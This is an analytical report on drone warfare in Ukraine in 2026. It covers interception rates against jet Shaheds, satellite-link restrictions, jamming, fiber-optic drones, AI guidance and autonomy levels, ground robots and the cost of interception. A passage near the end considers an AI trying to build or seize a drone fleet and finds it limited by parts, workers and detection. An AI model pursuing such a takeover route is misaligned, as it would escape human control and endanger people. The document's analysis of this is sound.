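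Moskalenko says the new drones fly at more than 800 km/h, while other sources give 600 km/h for the Geran-5. Even at 600 km/h, they outrun the interceptors that had worked so well in the spring. Defence24 estimated in August that interceptor drones were bringing down only about 10 percent of the jet drones, or roughly 300.

The monthly totals, which include decoys, show the effect. They come from OBOZ.UA's *Росія намагається протиснути Київ каталізацією терору* (2026), and the last two columns are calculated from its counts.

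| Month, 2026 | Launched | Stopped | Share stopped | Not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 8,150 | 7,642 | 93.8% | 508 |
| June | 5,749 | 5,289 | 92.0% | 460 |
| July | 4,515 | 4,073 | 90.2% | 442 |
| August | 5,004 | 4,307 | 86.1% | 697 |
| September | 6,438 | 5,575 | 86.6% | 863 |
| October | 6,076 | 5,294 | 87.1% | 782 |
| November | 5,990 | 5,182 | 86.5% | 808 |

Russia switched to faster drones but launched fewer of them. Kyle Glen, who tracks the campaign at the Centre for Information Resilience, a research group, attributes the fall in launches after May to the jets, which cost more and are harder to build. The trade worked in Russia's favor from August on. In November it launched about 2,200 fewer drones than in May, but 300 more got past the defense. Ukraine was still doing better than in October 2025, when it failed to stop about 1,070 drones out of a smaller total.

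The number of drones Russia launches also depends on more than how drones and interceptors perform against each other. OBOZ.UA reports, for example, that attacks from Crimea fell in November because the road section of the Kerch Bridge had been destroyed.

Ukraine's interception rate against jet-powered drones alone recovered quickly. At the start of September, officials reported stopping about 60 percent of them. On September 30 the Air Force announced a record of 84 percent, or 146 jet-powered drones, in one daytime raid, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026). The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank, estimated the rate at about 77 percent by mid-October.

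The General Staff's lower figure of nearly 60 percent for the Geran-4 is a three-month average, according to UA.News' *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones*. It includes the bad weeks of August, so it is a poor measure of how well the defense was doing by October.

It is unclear which weapons contributed most. The General Staff says fighter aircraft (the F-16, Mirage and MiG-29) played a key role. ISW credits interceptor drones with the greatest success. Defence24's *Ukrainians found a way to deal with Russian jet-powered drones* (2026) also suspects that Ukraine reorganized its interceptor crews, but notes that the Ukrainians have not explained the improvement.

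Fighters and interceptors probably both helped. Ukraine had fighters from the start of the jet campaign, and Breaking Defense (2026) describes a RUSI report on new tactics Ukrainian pilots developed to shoot down drones more cheaply. But a fighter has to use either a scarce missile or its cannon. Using the cannon takes great skill and puts the pilot at risk, and hunting drones takes the aircraft away from other missions. Ukraine has also put gun turrets in and around Kyiv, though covering the whole country with them would take a lot of time and money.

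Faster interceptors entered service during the same weeks. On August 14 Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defense minister, announced that jet-powered interceptors capable of 600 km/h were undergoing combat tests. The first, the Alexa Spatium, officially entered service a week later, and crews can reuse it if it finds no target. Others are still in development, including the F-Jet 80, which its maker says has already intercepted several Russian drones.

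### The week of November 22 to 28

UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* reports that Russia launched an average of 273 drones a day this week, or 1,911 in total. According to the General Staff's figures, 1,126 of these were jet-powered, and Ukraine shot down 871 of them, or 77.4 percent. It stopped 91 percent of the 785 others.

Roughly 325 drones got through that week, including 255 jet drones and about 70 others. Vivdych (2026) reached the same figures in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* for Euromaidan Press. Jets were 59 percent of the launches but 78 percent of the drones that got through. If Ukraine had stopped jets at the same rate as the others, about 170 drones would have got through.

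Russia can't keep up that pace on its estimated production of 3,000 jets a month, or about 700 a week. It must have drawn on stocks to launch 1,126, unless the estimate is too low. UNN's *Ukraine intercepts up to 99% of Russian attack drones* (2026) reports that Bohdan Dolintse, a Ukrainian aviation expert, treats 3,000 a month as a target for the end of 2026 and doubts that anyone knows whether Russian industry can reach it.

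A single drone that gets past defenses can do great harm. On October 29, a jet-powered drone hit a suburban train at a station in Dnipro and killed at least 14 people. Daytime strikes killed at least 19 people across Ukraine that day, according to an ISW assessment summarized in Interfax-Ukraine's *РФ посилює денні удари по Україні* (2026).

More drones have also been reaching Kyiv. *Russian drones flew nearly half of Earth's circumference over Kyiv* (Rannou, 2026) reports that the Ukrainian data-journalism outlet Texty counted more than 630 drones over the capital between August 1 and October 20, twice as many as in the same period of 2025. This is useful separate evidence because it counts the drones that reached the city, not the share that Ukraine stopped. It doesn't show how many of them hit something.

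### The Starshield restrictions

Many interceptors need a satellite connection to fly fast enough to catch a jet. They get it from Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink internet service. Between October 14 and 24, 2026, a speed limit on the terminals disrupted those flights. ISW calculated that the share of jets Ukraine stopped fell from 77 percent to about 74 percent in that period, according to UNN's *Starshield outages reduced the Ukrainian Armed Forces' interception of Russian drones* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the Ukrainian military had broken Starlink's terms of use by using it for drone strikes.

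If Russia was launching around 94 jets a day, roughly its average in November, a three-point drop in Ukraine's interception rate against them would have let about 30 more through over the 11 days. That rate has varied between 59 and 84 percent from one attack to the next, so a drop this small could have happened without any restrictions. Other weapons may also have made up for some of the missing interceptors.

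Andrii Biletskyi, who commands a group of Ukrainian forces, described a more serious problem. He said the speed limit left Ukrainian cities "partly unprotected", according to *ISW*, a live report by the Moldovan newspaper Ziarul de Gardă. A national average could hide a large gap over one city, but no published figures break the dip down by region.

The restrictions ended on October 24, Ukrainian officials told Euronews, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. Ukraine had run into the same dependence months earlier. In February, at Ukraine's request, SpaceX cut off Starlink terminals that Russian forces were using without permission, but this also disconnected some Ukrainian units and left parts of the front without interceptors. ISW still considers cheap, fast interceptor drones Ukraine's best chance of keeping its interception rate high, so the more Ukraine relies on them, the more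 a decision in the United States could weaken its defense.

### What the rates count

Ukraine counts a drone as neutralized if its forces shot it down or "suppressed" it, meaning that jamming stopped it from reaching its target. The General Staff concludes from its 83 percent overall rate for November 22 to 28 that five out of six drones failed to reach their targets, according to UNN's *The General Staff reported how many Russian aerial targets were shot down*. But nobody outside the Russian military knows each drone's target, and a jammed drone may still cause damage where it lands.

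Decoys raise the share of drones that Ukraine counts as stopped. Russia sends foam-and-plywood drones called Gerbera and Parody alongside armed ones to use up interceptors and confuse the radar picture. Military Times, citing Defence-UA, reported that decoys made up about a third of mass attacks in early 2026. The Kyiv Independent reported in May 2025 that about half of the drones on Ukrainian radar carried no warhead, and that many of these appeared in the data as "Lost/Fell". If Ukraine counts an unarmed drone that crashes in a field as stopped, that share rises even though the drone posed no threat.

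Counting decoys as stopped drones may explain most of the gap between jets and other drones. The 785 drones without jet engines in the week of November 22 included both ordinary Shaheds and decoys. If, for example, half were decoys and Ukraine counted them all as stopped, the 70 or so drones that got through would all have been among the 392 armed ones. Ukraine would then have stopped 82 percent of the armed drones, not 91 percent, and the jets, at 77 percent, would be only slightly harder to stop.

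The published numbers aren't enough to settle this because the General Staff doesn't report decoys separately. But Dolintse's claim that Ukraine intercepts 95 to 99 percent of conventional attack drones is hard to accept, since the official rate is lower even with decoys included.

Morning reports have a different problem, because the Air Force publishes them while drones are still in the air. The table covers four nights after the November week. The November 29 figures come from UA.News' *On the night of November 29, air defense forces shot down* (2026), and the rest from three UNN reports: *Russia attacked Ukraine with 77 drones, most of them jet-powered*, *Russia attacked Ukraine with 88 drones* and *Russia attacked Ukraine with 71 drones*.

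| Night ending | Jets stopped | Other drones stopped | Not stopped when the Air Force reported | Places hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 29 | 55 of 93 (59%) | 46 of 47 (98%) | 39 | 27 |
| December 2 | 34 of 52 (65%) | 23 of 25 (92%) | 20 | 12 |
| December 3 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 47 of 52 (90%) | 12 | 11 |
| December 4 | 39 of 51 (76%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 27 | 12 |

Ukraine stopped 68 percent of the jet drones over these nights, down from 77 percent the previous week, though later reports may raise the 68 percent figure. Vivdych (2026) noted on December 2, in *Jet drones made up 52 of 77 in Russia's overnight wave*, that Ukraine had stopped a smaller share of jet drones than of other drones for the third night running.

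The result for December 4 may look like the opposite because up to ten drones were still flying when the Air Force counted. Slow drones take longer to arrive, so they are more likely to be missing from a morning count. Ukraine is unlikely to have suddenly lost the ability to shoot down propeller-driven drones.

On all four nights, the drones that Ukraine failed to stop outnumbered the places hit. Some were still in the air, and several may have hit the same place. Debris from drones that Ukraine shot down fell on 13 places on November 29 alone, and the count of places hit leaves out this damage.

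Small daily totals can also mislead. On November 3, Ukraine stopped 56 of the 74 jets Russia sent, or 76 percent, and six of the seven other drones in that wave. Defence24 reported that Ukraine stopped propeller-driven drones at the same 76 percent rate as jets, but that figure is the rate for all 81 drones, most of which were jets.

Monthly counts differ too. For May 2026, Glen gives nearly 7,500 launches and OBOZ.UA gives 8,150. For November, Owl Insight's *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (2026) lists 6,421 launches and 5,284 drones stopped, or 82 percent. That would mean about 1,140 got through, compared with OBOZ.UA's 808.

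Owl Insight also lists more missiles shot down than launched that month, so its tally contains at least one error. Part of the difference may arise because the Air Force has sometimes counted the Geran-5 as a missile and sometimes as a drone, according to OBOZ.UA.

Still, Ukraine publishes enough data for outsiders to calculate an interception rate. Russia's defense ministry claimed to have destroyed 15,848 Ukrainian drones in November, but it doesn't publish how many Ukraine launched, so nobody can tell from its figures how well Russian defenses work.

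### How long each advantage lasted

The dates below are approximate, because one side's advantage usually faded over several months.

| Advantage | From | Until | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia: cheap Shaheds against scarce missiles | October 2022 | spring 2023, when mobile gun crews were at work | up to about 7 months |
| Ukraine: gun crews and jamming | spring 2023 | March 2025, when leakage jumped | about 2 years |
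| Russia: mass launches, higher flight and decoys | March 2025 | early 2026, when interceptor drones became common | about a year |
| Ukraine: propeller-driven interceptors | February 2026 | July 2026, when Russia launched jets in large numbers | about 5 months |
| Russia: jets | July 2026 | partly over by October 2026 | about 3 months, then smaller |

The most recent advantages were the shortest, which suggests that both sides are adapting faster, but the evidence is weak because there are only five cases and their start dates depend on judgment. OBOZ.UA's monthly review suggests that Russia's adaptation slowed instead. Analysts could confirm a new modification of a Russian strike drone every three or four days during the summer of 2026, but found only isolated ones in November.

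Ukraine's answers also look faster than they were because work on them began long before they were needed at scale. Interceptors were making most of the Shahed kills over Kyiv 22 months after the Brave1 competition. Ukrainian crews had met jet-powered drones by March 2025, about 16 months before Russia launched them in large numbers. An engineer on one interceptor program told the Kyiv Independent that this slow introduction had given his team advance warning, and that by August 2026 it already had prototypes fast enough to engage the jets.

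## Why did jamming push drones toward AI guidance, and how much can AI direct now?

Russia launched about 200 long-range drones a day at Ukraine in November 2026, but it uses far more along the front line. Ruslan Muzychuk, a spokesman for Ukraine's National Guard, said it used more than 9,600 there in a single day that October, up from about 2,500 a year earlier (Censor.NET, *Number of Russian drones on front lines has nearly quadrupled*, 2026). Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defense minister, says drones now carry out more than 95 percent of strikes there (Thomas, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, 2026), while CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* gives roughly 80 percent for both sides.

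### The radio link

An FPV pilot needs the radio link until impact. Jamming works best in the last seconds, when the drone is close to the jammer and far from its pilot, because a radio signal's power falls with the square of distance. If the pilot is 10 km away, the jammer is 100 meters away and both transmit equally strongly in all directions, the drone receives the jammer's signal 10,000 times as strongly as the pilot's. Real transmitters differ, but the pilot's still has to overcome a very large disadvantage from distance.

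Only 10 to 20 percent of manually flown FPV drones hit their targets, according to CSIS interviews summarized in The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. Interviewees blamed unstable radio links and a shortage of skilled pilots.

Jamming is the cheapest defense because it uses no ammunition and can affect many drones at once. Suppose 100 drones attack, jamming stops 60, and guns and interceptors stop 70 percent of the rest. Twelve get through. If none of the 100 needs a radio link, the crews have to engage all 100 instead of 40, and 30 get through. Even more get through if the crews run out of time or ammunition.

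Defenders also lose drones to jamming, and Defence24 reports that electronic warfare accounts for most of Ukraine's interceptor drone losses. Both attackers and defenders therefore have a reason to do without a radio link, and they have done so mainly by using a cable or letting software steer.

Better satellite receivers can also counter jamming without AI. Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) reports that researchers credit the bombs' improvement to modernized satellite navigation.

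### Drones on a cable

A fiber-optic drone trails a cable thinner than fishing line that carries the pilot's commands and the camera's picture, so it has no radio signal to jam. Russia first used such drones in large numbers in August 2024, after Ukrainian troops had crossed into its Kursk region, according to the Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*. The drones watched and attacked the single road that supplied those troops. Ukraine lost 25 percent more vehicles in Kursk than Russia did, and withdrew in March 2025. The drones contributed to that, as did Ukraine's dependence on one road.

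Ukraine copied the fiber-optic drone within months and approved more than 80 designs of its own. By September 2026, 70 percent of the drones its National Guard used were fiber-optic, up from about 20 percent, as Vivdych reported in *20% to 70%* (2026).

The fiber-optic cable limits the drone's range and payload. Fedorov said Russia began using drones with a range of up to 50 km in late 2025, according to Forsal's *Ukraina wdraża wieżyczkę AI do zestrzeliwania dronów na włóknie optycznym* (2026). But a longer cable weighs more, and the warhead becomes much less effective beyond about 15 km, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal in June 2026. The cable also makes both armies dependent on China, which has more than 60 percent of the world's optical-fiber production capacity, according to Taiwan's Central News Agency (2026).

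Russia first attacked the city of Kharkiv with a fiber-optic FPV drone on February 25, 2026. The drone hit a tree and injured nobody, 24 Kanal reported. Hezbollah has also used such drones against Israeli soldiers in Lebanon, and the Atlantic Council mentions reports of them among Sudanese militias and Mexican cartels.

Defenders can still shoot these drones, block them with nets or detect them by radar and sound. Ukraine has deployed a gun turret that detects and tracks drones and calculates where to aim, and an operator authorizes the shot by pressing one button. Forsal reported in May 2026 that more than ten units had the turret. Shooting stops one drone at a time, while nets can stop more than one but need repair after a hit.

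### The 91 percent claim

Ukraine reports much better results against two other Russian drones that fly near the front. The Lancet, a loitering munition, can circle while its operator looks for a target and costs up to $68,000. The Molniya is far simpler, and its basic version cost about $1,500 in May 2026. The Spanish outlet Libertad Digital gives both prices and reports that Russia launched 7,947 of the two types from October 29 to November 4, 2026. Ukraine's General Staff says its forces stopped 7,225 of them, or 91 percent.

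The claim covers seven days and comes from one side in the war. The General Staff did not report how many drones each kind of weapon stopped. UA.News writes that Ukraine "neutralized" them, which can include jamming, while Libertad Digital writes that it shot them down. The single rate for both types also doesn't show whether the rate for $1,500 drones differed from the rate for $68,000 ones.

Even at 91 percent, 722 drones got through that week, or about 100 a day. The claim also covers only Lancets and Molniyas. Russia launched about 1,135 of them a day, roughly an eighth of the 9,600 drones Muzychuk counted on one day in October. The two officials may have counted differently, but most of the drones at the front were evidently of other types, including FPV drones.

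On November 19, two weeks after the end of that period, Serhii Beskrestnov, the presidential adviser, warned that Russia had stepped up its use of Molniyas on fiber-optic cable in several areas. NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026) reports that Russia had tried this a year earlier without adopting it widely. The switch to cable could undo much of Ukraine's success if jamming accounted for many of the 7,225 stopped drones, but it would matter much less if guns and interceptors stopped most of them. The most serious gap in the claim is therefore that it doesn't break down the stopped drones by weapon.

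### Navigation, recognition and the final approach

A cable keeps the pilot in control, but software can take over some of the pilot's work. The word "autonomous" doesn't reliably indicate how much of that work the software does. Tech Policy Press' *Military AI* (2025) points out that people often apply the word to machines that only follow preprogrammed instructions.

**Navigation without satellites.** A drone that loses its satellite signal has to estimate its position from its speed and heading, and the errors add up. A one-degree heading error puts it 3.5 km off course after 200 km. The drone can correct this by matching camera images of the ground with stored ones. CSIS describes AI navigation aids as routine in Ukraine, so their use in combat is well documented, but their accuracy is not. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) warns that a system error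 during a 200 km flight could endanger friendly troops or civilians. Defence24 describes satellite-free navigation for Ukraine's interceptor drones as still in development.

**Target recognition.** Software on Ukrainian drones used to recognize targets from about 300 meters. The average in combat is now about 1 km, and it reaches 2 km in ideal conditions, according to CSIS figures in The Decoder's article. An FPV drone flying at 110 km/h covers 1 km in 33 seconds and 300 meters in about 10. The longer range lets the software lock on before the drone comes close to the jammer. The article doesn't report how often the software misidentifies targets. Its makers also designed it to spot decoys, but the article reports no test of that.

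Recognition software needs a lot of power. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, estimates that a small drone carrying a data-center AI chip and a spare battery could run the chip for about ten seconds. Most drones therefore send their pictures to a computer on the ground, so they still depend on a link. Radio jamming doesn't affect a fiber-optic link, so cable and AI can work together. Drones that recognize targets on board must use smaller models that do a narrower job. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman told UNN that such software compares camera images with stored examples and does not "understand" the situation as an operator would.

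**Terminal guidance** is the best-documented use of AI on drones at the front. The pilot still selects the target before the software takes over. CSIS found that terminal guidance raised the hit rate of FPV drones from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent.

To have a 90 percent chance of at least one hit, a crew needs 11 to 22 drones at the lower hit rates but only two at the higher ones. These figures assume that drones fail independently, but one jammer can stop every drone in the group. Against jamming, sending more drones is therefore a poor substitute for guidance that needs no link.

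One Ukrainian company sells a guidance module for $50 to $100. An FPV drone costs $300 to $400, according to Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower* (2026). Adding the module lowers the cost per hit from about $2,300 to about $570, using the midpoints of these price ranges.

The hit rates come from dozens of interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, some of whom have a product to sell, rather than from a controlled test. They date from early 2025, and Russia has had time to adapt since. Breaking Defense, covering the same research, reported a smaller improvement, of three or four times.

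Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-guided drones in 2024, about 0.5 percent of its drone purchases. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated that the military wanted to raise the share to at least half in 2025. The National Guard's figures for 2026 suggest that cable drones spread faster than she expected, at least in that force. Cable drones can also carry guidance software, however.

Ukraine's interceptor drones have gone further. Defence24 reported that by early June 2026 they had automated roughly 95 percent of the work of intercepting a Shahed. The operator chooses the target and authorizes the attack, and the interceptor works out its course, identifies the Shahed and steers into it. The 95 percent figure does not measure how many Shaheds are destroyed. This software also has an easier task in the sky than on the ground, because there are fewer things to confuse with the target.

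### Drones that pick their own targets

In 2026 Ukraine started using drones that apparently find targets for themselves. Experts cited in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) say its Hornet drones can identify and track targets after a crew launches them toward an area. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defense publisher Janes, said Ukraine could send hundreds toward a rough area more than 100 miles away and let AI direct them to military targets. He was describing what the system can do, and the article doesn't give a hit rate.

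Outside observers can't easily tell how much of a strike by these drones the software directs. The Bloomberg report lists access to Starlink as another advantage of Ukraine's medium-range drones. If an operator can watch through a satellite link, a video of a strike doesn't show whether a person or the software chose the target. In June, George Barros, an analyst at the Institute for the Study of War, forecast that Russia would neutralize the drones' advantage within about six months. Russia could disperse its depots, put up nets and move in more air defenses, none of which depend on jamming.

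Russia's V2U is probably the clearest case of a drone acting on its own. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, reports that Ukrainian technicians found no parts for operator control in the V2Us they examined, but did find enough computing power to run software that recognizes targets and makes decisions. Others had seen V2Us fly in heavily jammed areas and choose targets themselves. Beskrestnov estimated in May 2025 that Russia was using 30 to 50 a day, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). That was at most 2 percent of the roughly 2,500 drones a day Russia was using that autumn. Without a hit rate, we can't rule out that the V2U is mostly an expensive way to collect training data.

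| System | Who chooses the target | Who steers at the end | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FPV drone | pilot | pilot | routine in combat |
| FPV drone with terminal guidance | pilot | software | combat use; hit rates from interviews |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | operator | software | combat use; no separate hit rate |
| Hornet | software, inside an area people choose | software | combat use; experts' descriptions |
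| V2U | software | software | Ukrainian examination of captured drones |

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* states that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", but it also calls the V2U "fully autonomous". These statements conflict unless they use different standards. The V2U appears to meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. CSIS's stricter standard is a machine that, given a goal, plans its own route, finds the target and decides how to attack it. Nobody has shown a drone doing all of that in combat.

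### Coordination and planning

In Ukraine's "Spiderweb" operation in June 2025, 117 FPV drones attacked several Russian airfields at once. Just Security reports that the drones damaged or destroyed more than 40 aircraft and cost about $117,000 in total. A coordinated surprise attack like this needs good planning but doesn't require drones that communicate with one another.

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that front-line drones are mostly remote-controlled and "not really working cooperatively in any way". He expects swarms to arrive over the next several decades. The V2U is a partial exception. Bondar reports that V2Us have flown in groups and used visual markings to coordinate, though she calls this only "swarm-like". Companies in Ukraine's Brave1 program are developing swarms of interceptor drones,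 according to Forsal, but these are not yet in combat use.

For now, people and command software do most of the coordinating. Ukraine's DELTA software tracks whose drone is where, streams the drones' video with AI analysis, and helps manage about 400 types of drones.

AI's role in planning missions is less certain. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) cites a 2024 *Time* report that Ukraine's military had begun using software from the American company Palantir to analyze intelligence and plan operations. Palantir's Gotham platform combines data from satellites, sensors, radar and social media and looks for connections. This use in war is documented, but commanders still make the decisions, and the account doesn't show that a language model does the planning.

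Language software has a clearer role in processing intelligence. A Ukrainian program called Griselda transcribes and analyzes intercepted Russian communications. Its founder claims it replaces 99 percent of the human work involved, but The Decoder cites no independent check of that figure.

*Defining Autonomy* predicts that command software will soon choose targets and order strikes without a human operator, and urges the Pentagon to treat such software as a weapon in its own right. With such software, the drone itself may need very little intelligence. A program on a server could choose targets and plan routes before launch, when jamming can't interrupt it, and ordinary preprogrammed drones could fly the routes. The planning would be the hard part, since the targets might move and the information might be wrong. There is no documented case of a language model running an attack this way in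 combat.

### Ground robots and humanoids

In April 2026 President Zelensky announced that Ukraine had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots. The Russian soldiers surrendered. He also said that ground robots had completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of the year, or almost 250 a day. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of missions attempted.

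Armies use ground robots mostly to carry supplies and evacuate the wounded, and also to lay or clear mines. The commander of Ukraine's National Guard said its ground robots and heavy cargo drones had delivered almost 3,900 tonnes to front-line positions and evacuated 348 servicemen, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Drones hit enemy target every 3 minutes, destroy one every 6* (2026). He didn't give separate figures for the robots and the drones. Ukraine has a strong reason to replace people in these jobs. Livingstone (2026), in *'We don't have infantry'*, describes an outnumbered army that increasingly relies on machines to hold its front line.

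The robots are largely remote-controlled. CSIS found that operators steered them by hand in an earlier attack without infantry, near Lyptsi in December 2024. Zelensky's 2026 announcement showed that robots could take a position, but The Decoder cautions that "unmanned" did not mean "autonomous".

Ground robots depend heavily on their radio link and lose it more easily than drones do. On perfectly flat ground, an operator whose antenna is 2 meters high can reach a robot whose antenna is 1 meter high from about 10 km away, and a drone flying at 100 meters from about 47 km. Hills and buildings shorten the robot's range much more than the drone's. A drone can relay the signal to the robot, but the robot then depends on that drone staying in the air.

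Driving a ground robot without a link would be harder for software than flying a drone, because the ground is full of mud, craters, wreckage and mines. The robot is also slow. At 8 km/h, it needs 75 minutes to cover 10 km, while an FPV drone needs less than six. The longer trip gives the enemy more time to find the robot, and the battery has to last the whole way while moving the load. A crew that loses a $400 drone can launch another, but if a robot breaks down or gets stuck, someone has to go out and fix it, which exposes the soldiers it was supposed to protect.

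Humanoid robots are much further from this kind of use. The machines Zelensky credited (the Ratel, TerMIT, Ardal, Rys, Zmiy, Protector and Volia) run on wheels or tracks. A wheeled robot can stop and switch off its motors, but a humanoid has to keep its balance, which takes power and gives it another way to fail. Current humanoids usually run for a few hours on a charge. They make sense in surroundings built for human bodies, such as stairs, doors and vehicles, so a future threat from them would arise in buildings before battlefields. Manufacturers' videos are weak evidence of how humanoids would perform there against someone trying to stop them.

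### The work that still needs people

One FPV strike takes three to six people, according to *Defining Autonomy*. They include a pilot, someone who monitors the sensors and any jamming, an engineer who prepares the explosive charge, and a commander who approves the attack. Software could replace all of them except the engineer.

If each four-person crew flies ten drones a day, launching 9,600 drones in a day would take 3,840 people. If AI did every job but the engineer's, it would still take 960 people, plus those who move the drones to the front. Transport is a serious job because FPV drones have a short range. In the Spiderweb operation, Ukraine had to get its drones deep into Russia before they could attack.

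Production involves far more people. Ukraine made about 3 million FPV drones in 2025, up from no more than 5,000 in 2022, and more than 500 companies build drones there. Just Security reports that almost 89 percent of Ukrainian drone makers depend on Chinese components and that one large defense company in Kyiv has more than 700 unfilled technical jobs. An AI trying to build its own drone fleet would face the same shortages of parts and workers, and orders at that scale would be hard to hide. Taking over a state's existing drones would avoid production, but people would still have to charge, arm and launch most of them.

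Drones also go out of date quickly. Some Ukrainian brigades rework up to half of the drones they receive before using them, and units sometimes wait months for equipment that is obsolete when it arrives. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* concludes that advantage depends increasingly on being able to keep changing a weapon after it enters combat. AI could speed up the software part of this work. People still have to replace radios or fit new cameras on thousands of drones by hand, and the robots now in service at the front mostly carry cargo.

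## What does it cost to stop a cheap drone?

Analysts measure the cost of stopping a drone in three ways. The price per shot is what one missile, shell or interceptor drone costs. The cost per kill is the price per shot divided by the probability that a shot destroys its target, because a weapon that works half the time needs two shots on average. The yearly cost of protecting a place adds radars, crews and repairs, and the defender pays it even if no drone comes.

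News reports mostly compare the price per shot with the price of the drone. In March 2026 Military Times put a Patriot, the American missile that Ukraine depends on against ballistic missiles, at over $3 million and a Shahed at $35,000. That is a ratio of about 85 to 1, which doubles if the crew fires two Patriots to be sure of a hit. But Ukraine tries to save its Patriots for missiles, so the ratio applies to its worst option and is a poor guide to what it usually spends to stop a drone.

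### Prices per shot

The prices below come mainly from Dilo's *Реактивні "Шахеди" змінюють ціну захисту* (2026), CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* (2026), Libertad Digital's *Ucrania desarrolla interceptores de 20.000 euros para contrarrestar los drones a reacción* (2026) and The Irish Times' *'It's not sustainable'* (2026). The Patriot's price is from the US Army's budget, as reported by WHMI, an American radio station.

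| Weapon | Price per shot | Figure from |
|---|---|---|
| Shell for a Gepard antiaircraft gun | about €560 | Dilo |
| Interceptor drone | $2,000–5,000 | CSIS; Military Times |
| Griffen jet-powered interceptor | under $10,000 | Dilo, citing an investor in its maker |
| New Ukrainian small missiles | $20,000–25,000 (target) | Libertad Digital |
| APKWS guided rocket | about $35,000 | Libertad Digital |
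| AIM-9X, fired by fighters | about $485,000 | The Irish Times |
| AIM-120, fired by fighters | over $1 million | The Irish Times |
| Patriot PAC-3 MSE | $3.8 million | WHMI |

Guns are more expensive than they look. A Gepard that fires 20 shells at a drone uses about €11,000 of ammunition, more than the price of two interceptor drones. Fighter missiles also cost more to use than the table shows, because an F-16 costs more than $25,000 an hour to fly.

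### Cost per kill

At the 60 percent success rate that President Zelensky gave for interceptor drones and the $3,000 to $5,000 price that Military Times reported, the cost per kill is

$3,000 / 0.6 = $5,000 to $5,000 / 0.6 = $8,300.

Against a $35,000 Shahed, that is a cost-exchange ratio between 0.14 and 0.24.

Syrskyi's February 2026 count of about 6,300 sorties and 1,500 kills looks much worse, at 4.2 sorties per kill. That would cost $12,600 to $21,000 per kill if no interceptor came back.

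Zelensky probably counted only interceptors that reached a target. If so, the 1,500 kills took 2,500 attempts, and the other 3,800 flights never reached a target, perhaps because the crew didn't find the drone or another weapon hit it first. An interceptor that hasn't rammed anything or exploded may be able to land and fly again. If all 3,800 could be reused, the cost per kill falls back to $5,000 to $8,300. If only half could, it is $8,800 to $14,700. Syrskyi did not say how many came back.

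The two figures also cover different periods. Zelensky gave his figure in late 2025, while Syrskyi's was for a winter month with difficult weather and a shortage of weapons, according to Ukrinform's *Interceptor drones shot down over 70% of Shahed drones over Kyiv*. Ukrainska Pravda's *Over 70% of Russian attack drones in Kyiv downed by interceptor drones* (2026) reported that crews were also still working out how to stop Shaheds flying at extremely low altitude.

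Syrskyi's count seems to cover only the defense against long-range drones. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026), a German political foundation, reports 5,059 such drones in February and an interception rate of 87 percent, or about 4,400 stopped. If interceptors made a third of those kills, as the air force says, they stopped about 1,470 drones, which is close to Syrskyi's number.

Mykhailo Fedorov's much broader count was 33,000 interceptor kills in March, roughly double the February total, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* (2026). That implies about 16,500 in February, 11 times Syrskyi's figure. Front-line drones must make up most of Fedorov's count, and they are often much cheaper than a Shahed, so a cost per kill that is good against Shaheds may not be good against them.

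Ukraine spends less than Russia even in the worst case, where each interceptor costs $5,000 and none return. At that price, Ukraine could use seven interceptors for every $35,000 Shahed before it spent more than Russia. In February it used at most 4.2.

### What a Shahed costs

All these ratios depend on the Shahed's price, which nobody outside Russia knows. CSIS collected early estimates of $20,000 to $30,000 from an Israeli missile expert, $50,000 from Forbes Ukraine and about $80,000 from a British analyst who had inspected a captured drone. It used $35,000, the midpoint between the lowest estimate and Forbes Ukraine's. Libertad Digital gives about $70,000. Russia reportedly paid Iran $200,000 each for the first imports, according to *Russian Drone Warfare Destruction Development Defence and Deterrence* (2025), but that price would include Iran's markup.

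The table shows the cost-exchange ratio at three prices. It assumes that rockets and missiles never miss, which flatters them.

| Defense, cost per kill | Shahed at $20,000 | at $35,000 | at $80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor drone, 60% success ($8,300) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Interceptor drone, February worst case ($21,000) | 1.05 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| APKWS rocket ($35,000) | 1.75 | 1 | 0.4 |
| AIM-9X ($485,000) | 24 | 14 | 6 |
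| Patriot ($3 million) | 150 | 86 | 38 |

Whether the defender spends less than the attacker depends on the Shahed's price only for the guided rocket and the worst-case interceptor. Even if a Shahed cost $100,000, a Patriot missile would cost 30 times as much.

CSIS called $35,000 a "conservatively high" price for a Shahed. It was assessing whether Russia gets good value from the drones, and a high price makes that harder to show. The same assumption is generous in an assessment of the defender's value for money, because it makes each drone shot down a larger loss for Russia.

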